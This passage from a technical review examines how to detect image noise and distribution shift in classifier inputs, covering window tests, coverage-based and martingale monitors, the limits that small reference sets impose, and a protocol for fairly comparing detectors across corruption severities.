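Each rate comes from 30 trials, which combine two datasets, five random splits and three shares of noisy images (10%, 50% and 100%). The 10% rate for small noise therefore means three alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce at least three alarms in 30 independent clean trials about 19% of the time, so three alarms are not clear evidence that the test detected the small noise.

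The low detection rate for medium noise, 37%, is not directly comparable with the estimate of 90 images for severity 1. It is an average that gives windows with a tenth of their images noisy the same weight as fully noisy ones. It also includes trials on black-and-white digits, where noise of ten grey levels probably has little effect on the classifier. If the test detected the noise only in the CIFAR-10 windows that were half or fully noisy, it would succeed in ten of the 30 trials, or 33%. The published averages do not show whether this happened.

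The paper's discussion lists medium noise among both the easy and the hard shifts to detect, but the detection rates support calling it hard. The paper's summary by strength is also a poor guide to noise, because the "small" group also includes small rotations, movements and zooms, and the removal of images from one class. With 10,000 images, the detection rate is 54% for the whole group but 10% for small noise alone.

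Rabanser and colleagues also compressed the images with an autoencoder and then applied a kernel test, which compares the compressed images as whole vectors rather than one number at a time. With ten images, this test detected large noise in 50% of trials, compared with 17% for the softmax test. Its advantage on large noise fits the earlier finding that noise is easier to detect in pixels than in a classifier's output. However, the kernel test detected medium noise in only 30% of trials, even with 1,000 images.

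### Windows in which only some images are noisy

A fault may affect only some of the images, for example those taken after dark. If a share p of the window is noisy, the average score rises by pd instead of d, and the sample size becomes approximately

n = 6.18/(pd)²

A window in which half the images are noisy needs four times as many images as a fully noisy one, and a window with 10% noisy images needs a hundred times as many. At a single-image AUROC of 0.75, this means about 7 images for the fully noisy window, 27 for the half-noisy one and 680 for the one with 10% noisy images.

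Rabanser and colleagues found the same order when they averaged over all their shifts, including those other than noise. With 50 images, the softmax test detected 61% of shifts that affected every image, 52% of those that affected half and 24% of those that affected a tenth. They suggest that outlier detection may work better when only a tenth of the images are affected. This is plausible for strong noise, which single-image detection can often catch, but mild noise in a tenth of the images is difficult for both approaches.

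Pullu and colleagues later reimplemented three of the study's other tests, which allows a closer check of the formula. The three were Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the raw pixels, the same tests on 32 random combinations of pixels, and a kernel test. Their detection rates differed from the published ones by 0.03 to 0.05 on average, and the largest differences, about 0.14, were for the random combinations. Pullu and colleagues did not repeat the softmax test, so the rates in the previous table still come only from the original experiments.

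For Gaussian noise, they plotted the median p-value over both datasets, all three noise strengths and five splits. A median below 0.05 means the test detected the noise in at least half of the trials. For the pixel test, the table compares the smallest window that achieved this with the size the formula predicts from the result for fully noisy windows.

| Share of noisy images | Smallest successful window | Predicted from the first row |
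|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | – |
| 50% | 200 | 200 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 5,000 |

The researchers tested no window size between 1,000 and 10,000, so the last row also agrees with the prediction. The other two tests were less sensitive. The kernel test succeeded only with 1,000 fully noisy images, the largest window tried with it, and the test on random combinations succeeded only with 10,000.

### Coverage-based detection

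A two-sample test has to process the whole reference set again for every window. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, reduce the reference set to a few numbers instead. They start from a classifier that gives an answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. The share of images that it answers is called its coverage. If noise lowers the classifier's confidence, coverage falls. The detector works in three steps:

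1. From m clean images, it chooses about log₂ m confidence thresholds that give evenly spaced coverages between 0 and 1. With 49,000 clean ImageNet photographs, there are 15 thresholds.
2. For each threshold, it calculates a lower bound on the coverage of clean images. In the experiments, the chance that the true coverage lay below the bound was at most 0.1%.
3. For each new window, it measures the coverage at every threshold and averages the results. It raises an alarm if a t-test finds this average significantly lower than the average of the bounds.

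Suppose three thresholds have bounds of 0.74, 0.49 and 0.24, which average 0.49. A window of 200 noisy images has coverages of 0.68, 0.42 and 0.19, which average 0.43. The t-test then checks whether chance could explain the difference of 0.06.

The average coverage of a window is roughly the probability that an image in it has higher confidence than a random clean image, because an image with higher confidence than 70% of clean images passes about 70% of evenly spaced thresholds. This coverage is about 0.5 for clean windows. In general, it is about 1 minus the single-image AUROC, so the coverage of 0.43 in the example corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57. The method therefore pools the same weak signal that single-image detection uses.

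The t-test treats the result at each threshold as a separate observation. With 15 thresholds, 200 images would count as 3,000 observations, although the 15 results for one image are closely related. The p-value can therefore be much too small, even if the lower bounds leave some margin. An operator should set the alarm level from results on clean windows rather than rely on the nominal 5%.

In a test on ImageNet with an EfficientNet classifier, Bar-Shalom and colleagues combined ImageNet-C corruptions at severities 1, 3 and 5 with rotations, adversarial attacks and two collections of unusual photographs. The table shows the average AUROC for telling shifted windows from clean ones.

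| Share of shifted images | Coverage-based detector | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on softmax outputs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| Two thirds | 98.2% | 96.1% |
| One third | 93.5% | 89.2% |

These averages cover window sizes up to 1,000 images, so about half of each figure comes from windows of more than 500. They also pool all kinds of shift, so they give little information about mild noise in small windows.

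Further experiments added Gaussian noise to ImageNet photographs at four strengths and recorded the accuracy of three networks.

| Noise σ | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV3 | ViT-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 65.2% | 75.5% |
| 0.1 | 79.0% | 62.8% | 71.8% |
| 0.3 | 74.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% |
| 0.5 | 68.6% | 42.6% | 22.3% |
| 1.0 | 46.1% | 13.8% | 0.6% |

The researchers probably added this noise after normalisation, since a ResNet-50 could hardly classify 46% of images correctly with σ = 1 on the 0–1 scale. At σ = 0.5, the ResNet-50 loses 12 percentage points of accuracy and ViT-T, a small Vision Transformer, loses 53. The two models' uncertainty scores probably also change by different amounts, so the noise level alone does not determine how many images a detector needs. The operator has to measure d with the classifier in use.

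The detailed results do not list noise separately, but they include another mild shift, a slight zoom that lowers the ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.8 points. The table gives the AUROC in percent for windows of different sizes. The last two rows show the results of applying single-image scores to every image in the window.

| Method | 10 images | 50 images | 100 images | 200 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
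|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage-based detector | 70 | 81 | 72 | 76 | 94 | 100 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, softmax outputs | 42 | 61 | 71 | 91 | 100 | 100 |
| Single-image entropy | 29 | 51 | 61 | 71 | 76 | 87 |
| Single-image top probability | 28 | 44 | 52 | 65 | 74 | 84 |

The coverage-based detector is best in the smallest windows, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is best with 200 and 500 images. Small differences mean little here because the sampling error must be large. The first row falls from 81 to 72 as images are added, although more images should not make detection harder, and values near 28 are far below chance.

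The zoom also shows that pooling can recover a very weak signal. Under the normal model, the AUROC for windows of k images is Φ(d√(k/2)). The coverage-based results for 100 to 500 images correspond to a d of about 0.08, or a single-image AUROC of about 0.52. The mean test would need nearly 1,000 images to detect such a shift, and the coverage-based detector reaches 100% at about that number.

The lower bounds detect only a loss of confidence. If strong noise makes a classifier more certain, coverage rises and the detector raises no alarm. Bar-Shalom and colleagues derived a matching upper bound for this case. In a test with artificial data from two classes, moving the classes further apart raised the classifier's confidence and violated the upper bound, as intended.

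### Monitoring a stream with a running bet

With a window detector, the operator must choose a window size before knowing how strong the noise will be, and false alarms accumulate over repeated tests. Kuang and Xia avoid both problems by updating a single measure of evidence after every image. They use only each new score's rank among a fixed set of n clean scores.

Suppose the clean scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.55. They divide the scale into five gaps: below 0.05, between each neighbouring pair, and above 0.55. If the stream is clean, the first new score has a probability of 1/5 of falling into each gap. If it falls above 0.55, the probability that the second does so too rises to 2/6, because the first result suggests that scores above 0.55 are fairly common among clean images. In general, the probability that image t of a clean stream falls into a given gap is

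(1 + number of earlier stream images in that gap)/(n + t)

The probability of three scores in a row above 0.55 is therefore 1/5 × 2/6 × 3/7 = 2.9%. A test that treated the ranks as independent would calculate (1/5)³ = 0.8% and raise too many false alarms.

The method measures evidence as a gambler's wealth, which starts at 1. Let u be the share of clean scores below the new score, and let Z be u minus its expected value from the formula above. After each image, the method multiplies the wealth by 1 + λZ. The bet λ lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on earlier images. It becomes positive when recent scores have been high and negative when they have been low.

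With the four clean scores, the method places no bet on the first image. If that image scores above 0.55, the rule sets λ to 1 for the second. The expected value of u is now 0.58. If the second image also scores above 0.55, u = 1, so Z = 0.42 and the wealth grows to 1.42. Two more such scores raise it to 1.92 and then 2.52. If the second score were instead below 0.05, the wealth would drop to 0.42.

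On a clean stream, the expected gain from every bet is zero, whatever the rule for choosing λ, so the wealth is a martingale. If a martingale starts at 1 and never becomes negative, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Raising an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

### Results on CIFAR-10-C

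Kuang and Xia tested the method on the softmax entropy of a ResNet-20, using 15 corruption types at severity 5, with ten random splits for each. The table gives the number of corrupted images each method needed to raise an alarm in 80% of these 150 trials.

| Method | 20 reference images | 30 reference images | 50 reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank bet on high or low scores | 28 | 23 | 20 |
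| Rank bet, combined version | 40 | 28 | 26 |
| Growing reference set | 176 | 61 | 40 |
| Fixed reference set with a safety margin | not within 5,000 | 3,757 | 94 |

The third method adds every incoming image to the reference set. After a shift, the set takes in corrupted images, which make later ones look normal. This matters most when the original reference set is small. The fourth method keeps the reference set fixed but subtracts a margin from every bet to allow for error in the clean scores. With few clean images, the margin can cancel most of the gain.

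The combined version splits its starting wealth between two bets, one on high or low ranks and the other on scores near the extremes of the clean range rather than its middle. The second bet helps when a shift makes some images more uncertain and others less, as corruption did with the vision-language models described earlier. In simulations where the scores spread out in both directions, the simple rank bet detected almost no shifts within 1,000 observations, while the combined version detected nearly all of them.

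A method could detect shift in 80% of trials without ever detecting it under three of the 15 corruption types, because three types make up 20% of the trials.

### From strong to mild noise

The strength of the rank signal is the single-image AUROC minus 0.5, the same quantity that lowers the average coverage. Kuang and Xia prove that, with enough clean images, the detection delay grows at most with the inverse square of this signal, apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving the signal therefore roughly quadruples the upper bound on the delay.

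Their simulations with 1,000 clean observations roughly follow this rule. When normal scores shifted by d = 2, 1.5 and 1, the method reached 80% detection after 11, 15 and 24 observations. The signal falls from 0.42 at d = 2 to 0.26 at d = 1, so the inverse square predicts a delay 2.6 times as long, and the observed delay was 2.2 times as long. At d = 1, the mean test needs only about six images. The method needs more because its guarantee covers continuous monitoring and it doesn't require choosing a window size.

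For severities 1 to 4, the paper's appendix plots detection curves without listing the delays. Scaling the simulated 24 observations by the inverse square gives rough estimates for the average softmax separation at each severity:

| Severity | AUROC minus 0.5 | Estimated delay with 1,000 clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | about 300 |
| 2 | 0.13 | about 95 |
| 3 | 0.17 | about 55 |
| 4 | 0.21 | about 37 |
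| 5 | 0.26 | about 24 |

The estimate for severity 5 is close to the measured 20 images, even though that measurement comes from a different network and only 50 clean images. The estimate for severity 1 is less certain, and the logarithmic factor could raise it to about 350 images.

Detection also takes longer if the noise begins late. For a shift of d = 2, the method needed 11 observations when the shift was present from the start, 27 when it began at observation 200, and 113 when it began at observation 4,000. The rule for choosing λ takes smaller steps as data accumulate, so the bet responds slowly after a long clean period. Restarting the monitor at intervals would restore its speed, but every restart brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm.

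Gradual deterioration in a camera takes even longer to detect. When the mean rose by 0.015 standard deviations with each observation, the method reached 80% detection after 68 observations, by which point the mean had risen about one standard deviation.

### Limits from a small reference set

More images from the stream cannot make up for too few clean ones. The average of 50 clean scores has a standard error of 1/√50 = 0.14 standard deviations, and mild noise with d = 0.21 raises the stream's average by only 1.5 times that amount. Even if the operator knew the stream's average exactly, a difference of that size could arise because the 50 reference images happened to be easier than usual.

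Kuang and Xia turn this into an upper limit. It applies to every test that keeps the probability of a false alarm to α without assuming anything about the distribution of scores. For a shift of d between normal distributions and n clean images,

power ≤ Φ(d√n − 1.645) at α = 5%

The formula for this limit is the same as for the power of the mean test, except that n is the number of reference images. At a single-image AUROC of 0.56 (d = 0.21) with 50 reference images, power cannot exceed about 45%, however long the stream is. Reaching 80% power requires at least 136 reference images. The table gives the limit for the average softmax separations on CIFAR-10-C.

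| Severity | Highest power, 20 clean images | Highest power, 50 clean images | Highest power, 200 clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 59% | 98% |
| 2 | 68% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 87% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Therefore, 20 to 50 clean images are enough to detect severity 5 corruption quickly, but not severity 1 corruption. Under this model, no distribution-free monitor with 50 clean images could detect average severity 1 corruption in 80% of cases.

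A reference set just above the minimum is still inefficient. In the mean test, the variation of the two averages adds up, so the window size n and the number of clean images m must satisfy

1/n + 1/m = d²/6.18

At an AUROC of 0.56, the window must contain about 420 images if there are 200 clean images, about 190 if there are 500, and about 160 if there are 1,000. Adding more clean images beyond that helps little, since the window cannot shrink below 136 images.

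The 5% false-alarm guarantee holds only on average over all the reference sets that an operator might have drawn. Someone who happens to collect 20 unusually easy photographs has a much higher chance of a false alarm, because an ordinary clean stream looks uncertain by comparison. Kuang and Xia prove that no useful test can remove this risk entirely. If a test kept the false-alarm probability to 5% for every possible reference set and every distribution of scores, it would detect real shifts with a probability of at most 5%. An operator can reduce the risk by collecting a larger reference set and drawing it at random from all the conditions in which the camera works normally.

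## Comparing detectors without confusing quality with severity

A detector can outscore a better one simply because it was tested on noisier images. Averaging the CIFAR-10-C results in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* over different severities gives an example. The plain softmax score has an average AUPR of 70.3% over severities 3 to 5, while DAPPr, the paper's new method, averages 69.6% over all five. Softmax looks better from these two averages, although DAPPr scores higher at every severity.

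| Severities in the average | Softmax | DAPPr |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 65.8% | 69.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 70.3% | 74.6% |
| 5 only | 75.0% | 79.7% |

Severity affects AUPR more than the choice of method does. Softmax's AUPR rises 18.6 points from severity 1 to 5, while the best method leads softmax by only 2.6 points at severity 1 and 4.7 at severity 5. Even the step from severity 1 to 2 adds 5.5 points, more than the best method's lead at any severity. Averages from two papers that used different severities are therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

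### The mix of corruptions

An average also depends on which corruptions it includes. Viviers and colleagues report that the likelihood from GLOW, the older normalizing flow, averages an AUROC of 57.7% on CIFAR-10-C but only 36.2% on ImageNet200-C. They attribute the drop to ImageNet200-C having fewer noise corruptions, which likelihood detects well.

The mix of corruption types can explain only a little of this drop. Noise makes up 4 of the 19 types in CIFAR-10-C and 3 of the 15 in ImageNet200-C, about a fifth in both. On the 15 types that the two sets share, GLOW's average on CIFAR-10-C is still 57.4%, so most of the difference must come from the images or their preparation. The largest fall is for glass blur, from 84% to 22%.

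The mix of corruption types matters much more within CIFAR-10-C. GLOW's likelihood averages an AUROC of 99.9% on the four noise types and 47.8% on the other 15. The next table shows the average AUROC that GLOW and a diffusion-based detector would have if noise types made up a different share of the test. A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to remove noise. The detector adds some noise to the test image, uses the model to reconstruct it, and measures how much the result differs from the original.

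| Share of noise types | GLOW, likelihood | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 61.7% |
| 21% (as in CIFAR-10-C) | 58.8% | 67.8% |
| 50% | 73.9% | 76.3% |
| 75% | 86.9% | 83.5% |
| All | 99.9% | 90.8% |

The diffusion model wins on CIFAR-10-C as released, but GLOW would win if noise made up more than about 60% of the corruption types. (The figure of 58.8% comes from the detailed results and differs slightly from the 57.7% in the paper's summary.)

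### A protocol for comparing detectors

These steps follow the order of the work:

1. Fix the classifier. Detectors that use a classifier's outputs should share one trained network, because a different network changes the uncertainty scores as well as the accuracy. Methods such as DAPPr change the training itself, so they can't share a network. The fairest comparison for them is a standard network of the same architecture with about the same clean accuracy. In the DAPPr comparison, clean accuracy differs by more than eight points between EDL and DAPPr, so the classifiers may account for some of the differences in detection.
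2. Keep the test corruptions out of training and tuning. A detector that has learned from them may fail on other faults. Tuning alone can change a result considerably: two settings of the diffusion model had average AUROCs of 63.1% and 67.5% on CIFAR-10-C. The spare corruption types in that set are suitable for choosing between settings.
3. Set each threshold on separate clean images, and use plenty of them. With 1,000 images, a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms can easily give 3.6% or 6.4%. Under the normal model with d = 1, the catch rate would be 21% in one case and 30% in the other, so two identical detectors could look different.
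4. Test every detector on the same noisy images at each severity, with the same photographs and the same noise draws. Harder pictures or stronger noise then can't explain a difference.
5. Add a random score as a floor and a detector trained on the test noise as a ceiling. They indicate how much of the noise is detectable at each level.
6. Plot the results against noise strength, with a separate curve for each corruption type. GLOW's average AUROC changes little between severity 1 (60.7%) and severity 5 (57.7%). Over the same range, its AUROC falls from 44% to 5% for Gaussian blur and rises from 24% to 92% for the "saturate" corruption.
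7. Report the weakest noise that each detector catches with 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate. Unlike an average, this figure doesn't improve when the experimenter adds stronger noise levels to the test.
8. Print the classifier's accuracy beside the detection results at each level, so that readers can tell alarms about harmful noise from alarms about harmless noise.
9. Compute confidence intervals by resampling photographs, because all noisy versions of a photograph have the same content.

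### The weakest noise a detector catches

The detection threshold in step 7 is the smallest noise strength σ at which power reaches 80% and remains at least that high at every stronger level tested. The second condition matters for scores that fall again under strong noise. If power crosses 80% between two levels, the experimenter can interpolate or add levels in between.

Papers usually report AUROC instead of power, but the normal model gives a rough conversion. Power of 80% at a 5% false-alarm rate requires d = 2.49, which corresponds to an AUROC of 96%. On CIFAR-10-C, the diffusion model's AUROC for Gaussian noise is 91.7% at σ = 0.06 (power of about 62%) and 98.2% at σ = 0.08 (about 91%), so the model's detection threshold is about σ = 0.07. GLOW's likelihood already has an AUROC of 100% at σ = 0.04, so its threshold must be lower, and finding it would require testing weaker noise.

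This measure can rank detectors in a very different order than an average does. The next table uses Viviers and colleagues' results on ImageNet200-C, with an AUROC of 96% in place of 80% power. The combined score uses both the likelihood and its gradient.

| Detector | Average AUROC, all 15 corruptions | Lowest severity of Gaussian noise with an AUROC of at least 96% |
|---|---|---|
| CovariateFlow, combined score | 72.3% | 5 |
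| GLOW, combined score | 64.5% | 3 |
| Diffusion model | 62.9% | 4 |
| GLOW, likelihood | 36.2% | 2 |
| CovariateFlow, likelihood | 25.5% | 4 |

CovariateFlow's combined score has the best average but reaches the threshold only at the strongest noise, falling just short at severity 4 with 95.7%. GLOW's likelihood has an average well below chance, yet it is the most sensitive to Gaussian noise. The averages in the first column are therefore a poor guide for an operator worried about a noisy sensor.

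A detection threshold is meaningful only with a stated window size, because pooling images lowers it. The threshold also needs a physical scale, such as the noise level σ for noise or the blur radius for blur. Averaging a radius with a noise level would be meaningless.

### Floor and ceiling detectors

If the threshold is set to flag 5% of clean images, a random score should also flag about 5% of noisy images at every severity. If it flags 9% of 1,000 noisy images instead, the test probably has a mistake, such as different thresholds for the two groups. The random score also gives the chance level for measures such as AUPR.

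The ceiling detector learns from clean and noisy images. The noise is the same type as in the test, but the photographs are different. This makes it the only exception to the rule against training on test corruptions. If it catches nearly all mildly noisy images and another detector catches few, the noise is detectable and the other detector is missing it. If both catch few, the shift itself may be too small to detect.

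In Becker and colleagues' study of object detectors, the classifier trained on clean and degraded images can serve as an approximate ceiling for detecting degradation. The object detector's confidence score covered 8% of the AUROC gap between chance and this ceiling at severity 1, and 69% at severity 5. Degradation was already fairly easy to detect at severity 1, but the confidence score hardly responded to it.

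A trained detector gives only an estimate of the true upper limit on performance. In the same study, the degradation manifold outperformed the trained detector at every severity. A larger network or more training images might raise the estimate.

For uncertainty scores, it helps to train two ceiling detectors, one on the pixels and one on the classifier's logits. Suppose the pixel detector catches 95% of mildly noisy images, the logit detector 30%, and the softmax score 10%. A better formula for the score could raise its detection rate by up to about 20 points. No formula that uses only the logits could recover the remaining 65 points, because the classifier has discarded the information needed.

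### Confidence intervals when images share photographs

For each corruption, CIFAR-10-C has 50,000 images, made from 10,000 photographs at five severities. If a detector flags a photograph at severity 2, it will probably flag it at severity 3 too. If the detector's results on any two versions of a photograph have a correlation of 0.6, the five versions tell us as much about the average catch rate as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5 independent images. The full set is then equivalent to about 14,700 independent images, and a standard error that treats all 50,000 as independent would be too small by a factor of 1.8.

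When an experimenter tests two detectors on the same photographs, the difference in their measured performance varies less than their separate confidence intervals suggest, because both detectors tend to do badly on the same ones.

Resampling accounts for both effects. The experimenter draws 10,000 photographs at random, allowing repeats, and includes every noisy version of each one with both detectors' scores. The experimenter repeats this, say, 1,000 times and recomputes the difference in power each time. The middle 95% of these differences form the interval. If the experimenter also resamples the clean images used to set the threshold, the interval includes the uncertainty from step 3.

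This interval doesn't cover differences between training runs. In the DAPPr comparison, the evidential method R-EDL leads softmax by 1.0 point at severity 1 and trails it by 1.4 points at severity 5, so their curves appear to cross. With five training runs each, the standard errors of these two differences are about 0.4 and 1.4 points. R-EDL's lead at severity 1 may well be real, but its deficit at severity 5 could easily be due to chance.

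### Two detectors whose curves cross

Suppose an experimenter follows the protocol with one classifier and two hypothetical detectors, A and B. The table gives the share of individual images that each detector flags at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Noise σ | Classifier accuracy | Detector A | Detector B | Random score | Trained on this noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
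| 0.02 | 93% | 30% | 8% | 5% | 90% |
| 0.04 | 90% | 55% | 25% | 5% | 99% |
| 0.06 | 84% | 70% | 65% | 5% | 100% |
| 0.08 | 76% | 78% | 92% | 5% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 67% | 82% | 99% | 5% | 100% |

Averaged over the five noisy levels, A catches 63% and B catches 58%. If the test had started at σ = 0.06, the averages would have been 77% for A and 85% for B, and B would also do better in a test at σ = 0.10 alone. B also has the better detection threshold, about 0.07 compared with 0.09 for A. But if the threshold required only 50% power, A would have the better one, about 0.04 compared with 0.05. No single number describes both curves, so the choice between detectors has to depend on how they will be used.

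Detector B suits an operator who wants alerts only for harmful noise. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the noise becomes harmful between σ = 0.04 and 0.06. B flags at most a quarter of images below that range and most images above it. At σ = 0.04, A flags 550 of 1,000 images, although the classifier misclassifies only 100, so at least 450 of A's alarms fall on correct predictions.

Detector A is better for someone who maintains the camera and wants an early warning. They can pool images, for example by raising an alarm when a detector flags at least 4 images in a window of 20, which happens by chance in 1.6% of clean windows. At σ = 0.02, A raises the alarm in 89% of windows and B in 7%. Both detectors could probably be improved, since a detector trained on this noise catches 90% of single images at that level (last column of the table).

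Near the crossing point, whether a difference is meaningful depends on the number of photographs. Suppose that at σ = 0.06, A alone flags 15% of the noisy images and B alone flags 10%. The 95% interval for A's five-point lead runs from about −2 to 12 points with 200 photographs, and from 3.6 to 6.4 points with 5,000.

### Tests that use only severity 5

Some recent papers test only the strongest corruption. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies 15 corruption types at severity 5 and describes this as the standard protocol of earlier work. Its task is to find images of unknown classes when known and unknown images have the same corruption, so its results do not measure how well a method detects noise. The paper also reports results on clean images, which show how much a ranking can depend on severity.

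The table gives the average AUROC of four methods with ImageNet as the known data. RMDS compares an image's feature distance from the nearest class with its distance from the training data as a whole. ODIN flattens the softmax probabilities and makes a small change to the image before scoring it. DART, the paper's own method, keeps running averages of the features of images that seem known and of those that seem unknown, and scores each new image by which average is closer.

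| Method | Clean images | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DART | 96.1% | 89.1% |
| RMDS | 91.0% | 50.7% |
| Softmax | 86.9% | 72.8% |
| ODIN | 81.9% | 80.0% |

RMDS beats ODIN by nine points on clean images but loses to it by 29 points at severity 5. Their curves must cross somewhere in between, but the paper doesn't report where, so an operator who expects severity 2 can't tell which detector to use.

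In Lee and colleagues' study, the ranking of detectors also changed with the corruption mix. On a mix of clean images and images with Gaussian noise, the gradient-based score GradNorm had an AUROC of 83.5% and ODIN 77.7%. On a mix of snow and JPEG compression, GradNorm had 79.5% and ODIN 97.4%.

A test at severity 5 can hide differences between noise detectors because several are close to perfect at that level. GLOW's likelihood and the diffusion model both have an AUROC of over 99.5% for severity 5 Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C. At severity 1, GLOW still has 100%, but the diffusion model has 75.6%.

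The BROAD benchmark uses only severity 5, as do Kuang and Xia's main results on detection delay. Strong corruption is a reasonable first check, since a method that fails there is unlikely to be useful for mild noise, but it is a poor basis for choosing between methods that pass.

Other papers report more detail. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* reports all five severities and the variation between training runs, but averages over corruption types. Viviers and colleagues give results for every type at every severity, which made it possible to recalculate their averages for other mixes.

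### The case for a single average

Viviers and colleagues defend the overall average by arguing that operators usually can't predict which corruption will occur. A detector that works very well on noise but fails on blur is risky for someone who might get either. Fixing a single measure in advance also makes it harder for researchers to pick favourable results from the 95 combinations of corruption type and severity in CIFAR-10-C.

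These are good reasons to report an average, provided that every detector is evaluated on the same test. DAPPr beats softmax in any average over the same severities because it does better at each one.

The argument is weaker when curves cross, because which detector has the better average then depends on the weights. Giving every condition in CIFAR-10-C equal weight amounts to predicting that blur (five types) will be more common than noise (four types) and that severity 5 will be as common as severity 1. An operator who knows little about future faults has no particular reason to expect this. A slowly failing sensor, for instance, may produce mild noise for months before strong noise.

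Researchers can report the average with its weights, along with the results for each corruption type so that others can apply their own weights. The detector's result on its worst corruption type should appear beside the average, since it should matter most to an operator who can't predict the fault. CovariateFlow's combined score has an average AUROC of 74.9% on CIFAR-10-C, but its AUROC for JPEG compression is 47.4%, slightly worse than guessing.

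### Learned and natural shifts

Synthetic corruptions may be the wrong test if they don't resemble the changes that occur in use. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) objected that researchers choose their test sets rather arbitrarily and that the best methods already score close to 100% on several of them. They proposed training a network to produce the shifted images.

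Their network turns an ordinary photograph into an altered one. During training, it minimises

realism loss − 2 × perceptual distance + ensemble disagreement

The realism loss comes from a second network trained to recognise generated images. Perceptual distance compares the features that a separate image network computes for the original and altered images, so subtracting it rewards visible change. Ensemble disagreement is the mutual information of several classifiers, and keeping it low is meant to preserve the original class.

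The researchers measured calibration on these images, not detection. The table gives the expected calibration error of two Vision Transformers trained on ImageNet.

| Test images | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 3.6% | 2.4% |
| ImageNet-V2, newly collected photographs | 7.4% | 7.3% |
| ImageNet-C at severity 5, average | 11.2% | 9.4% |
| ImageNet-A, unusually difficult photographs | 14.2% | 12.7% |
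| ImageNet-C at severity 5, worst corruption | 18.6% | 13.4% |
| Learned shift | 26.2% | 22.8% |

The learned shift produces the largest errors, partly because of the training loss. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that low disagreement encourages alterations that leave classifiers confident. Such images are close to a worst case for an uncertainty score, so they can reveal a weakness but not how often it would matter in practice.

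A harder test also doesn't necessarily give a different ranking. Four Vision Transformers had the same order of calibration errors on the learned shift as on ImageNet-C. Mukhoti and colleagues see such agreement as support for their benchmark. Four related networks are weak evidence, but if the agreement holds more widely, the lower scores mainly reflect the difficulty of the images. For noise, experimenters can make a saturated test harder just by lowering σ, which keeps the scale easy to interpret.

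Natural shifts are a better basis for comparing detectors than synthetic corruptions, since monitors are meant to detect real faults. Success on synthetic corruption doesn't guarantee success on natural shifts. For example, Becker and colleagues' monitor detected even mild synthetic corruption well, but when trained without synthetic weather, it was hardly better than chance at detecting real light snow.

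Natural photographs rarely come with a known severity or a clean version of the same scene. Pictures taken in snow may also show emptier roads and darker skies, and a detector could respond to those instead of the snow. A collection of natural shifts can therefore show that a detector fails, but not how strong a shift must be before the detector responds.

The two kinds of test work best in sequence. An operator can use synthetic noise to trace curves and choose a detector, then test that detector on natural images with its threshold unchanged. For sensor noise, the operator can combine the advantages of both by photographing a fixed set of scenes with the camera in use. Raising the camera's light sensitivity in steps while shortening the exposure makes the pictures noisier but keeps their brightness about the same. These images have real noise at graded strengths, and each has a clean counterpart.
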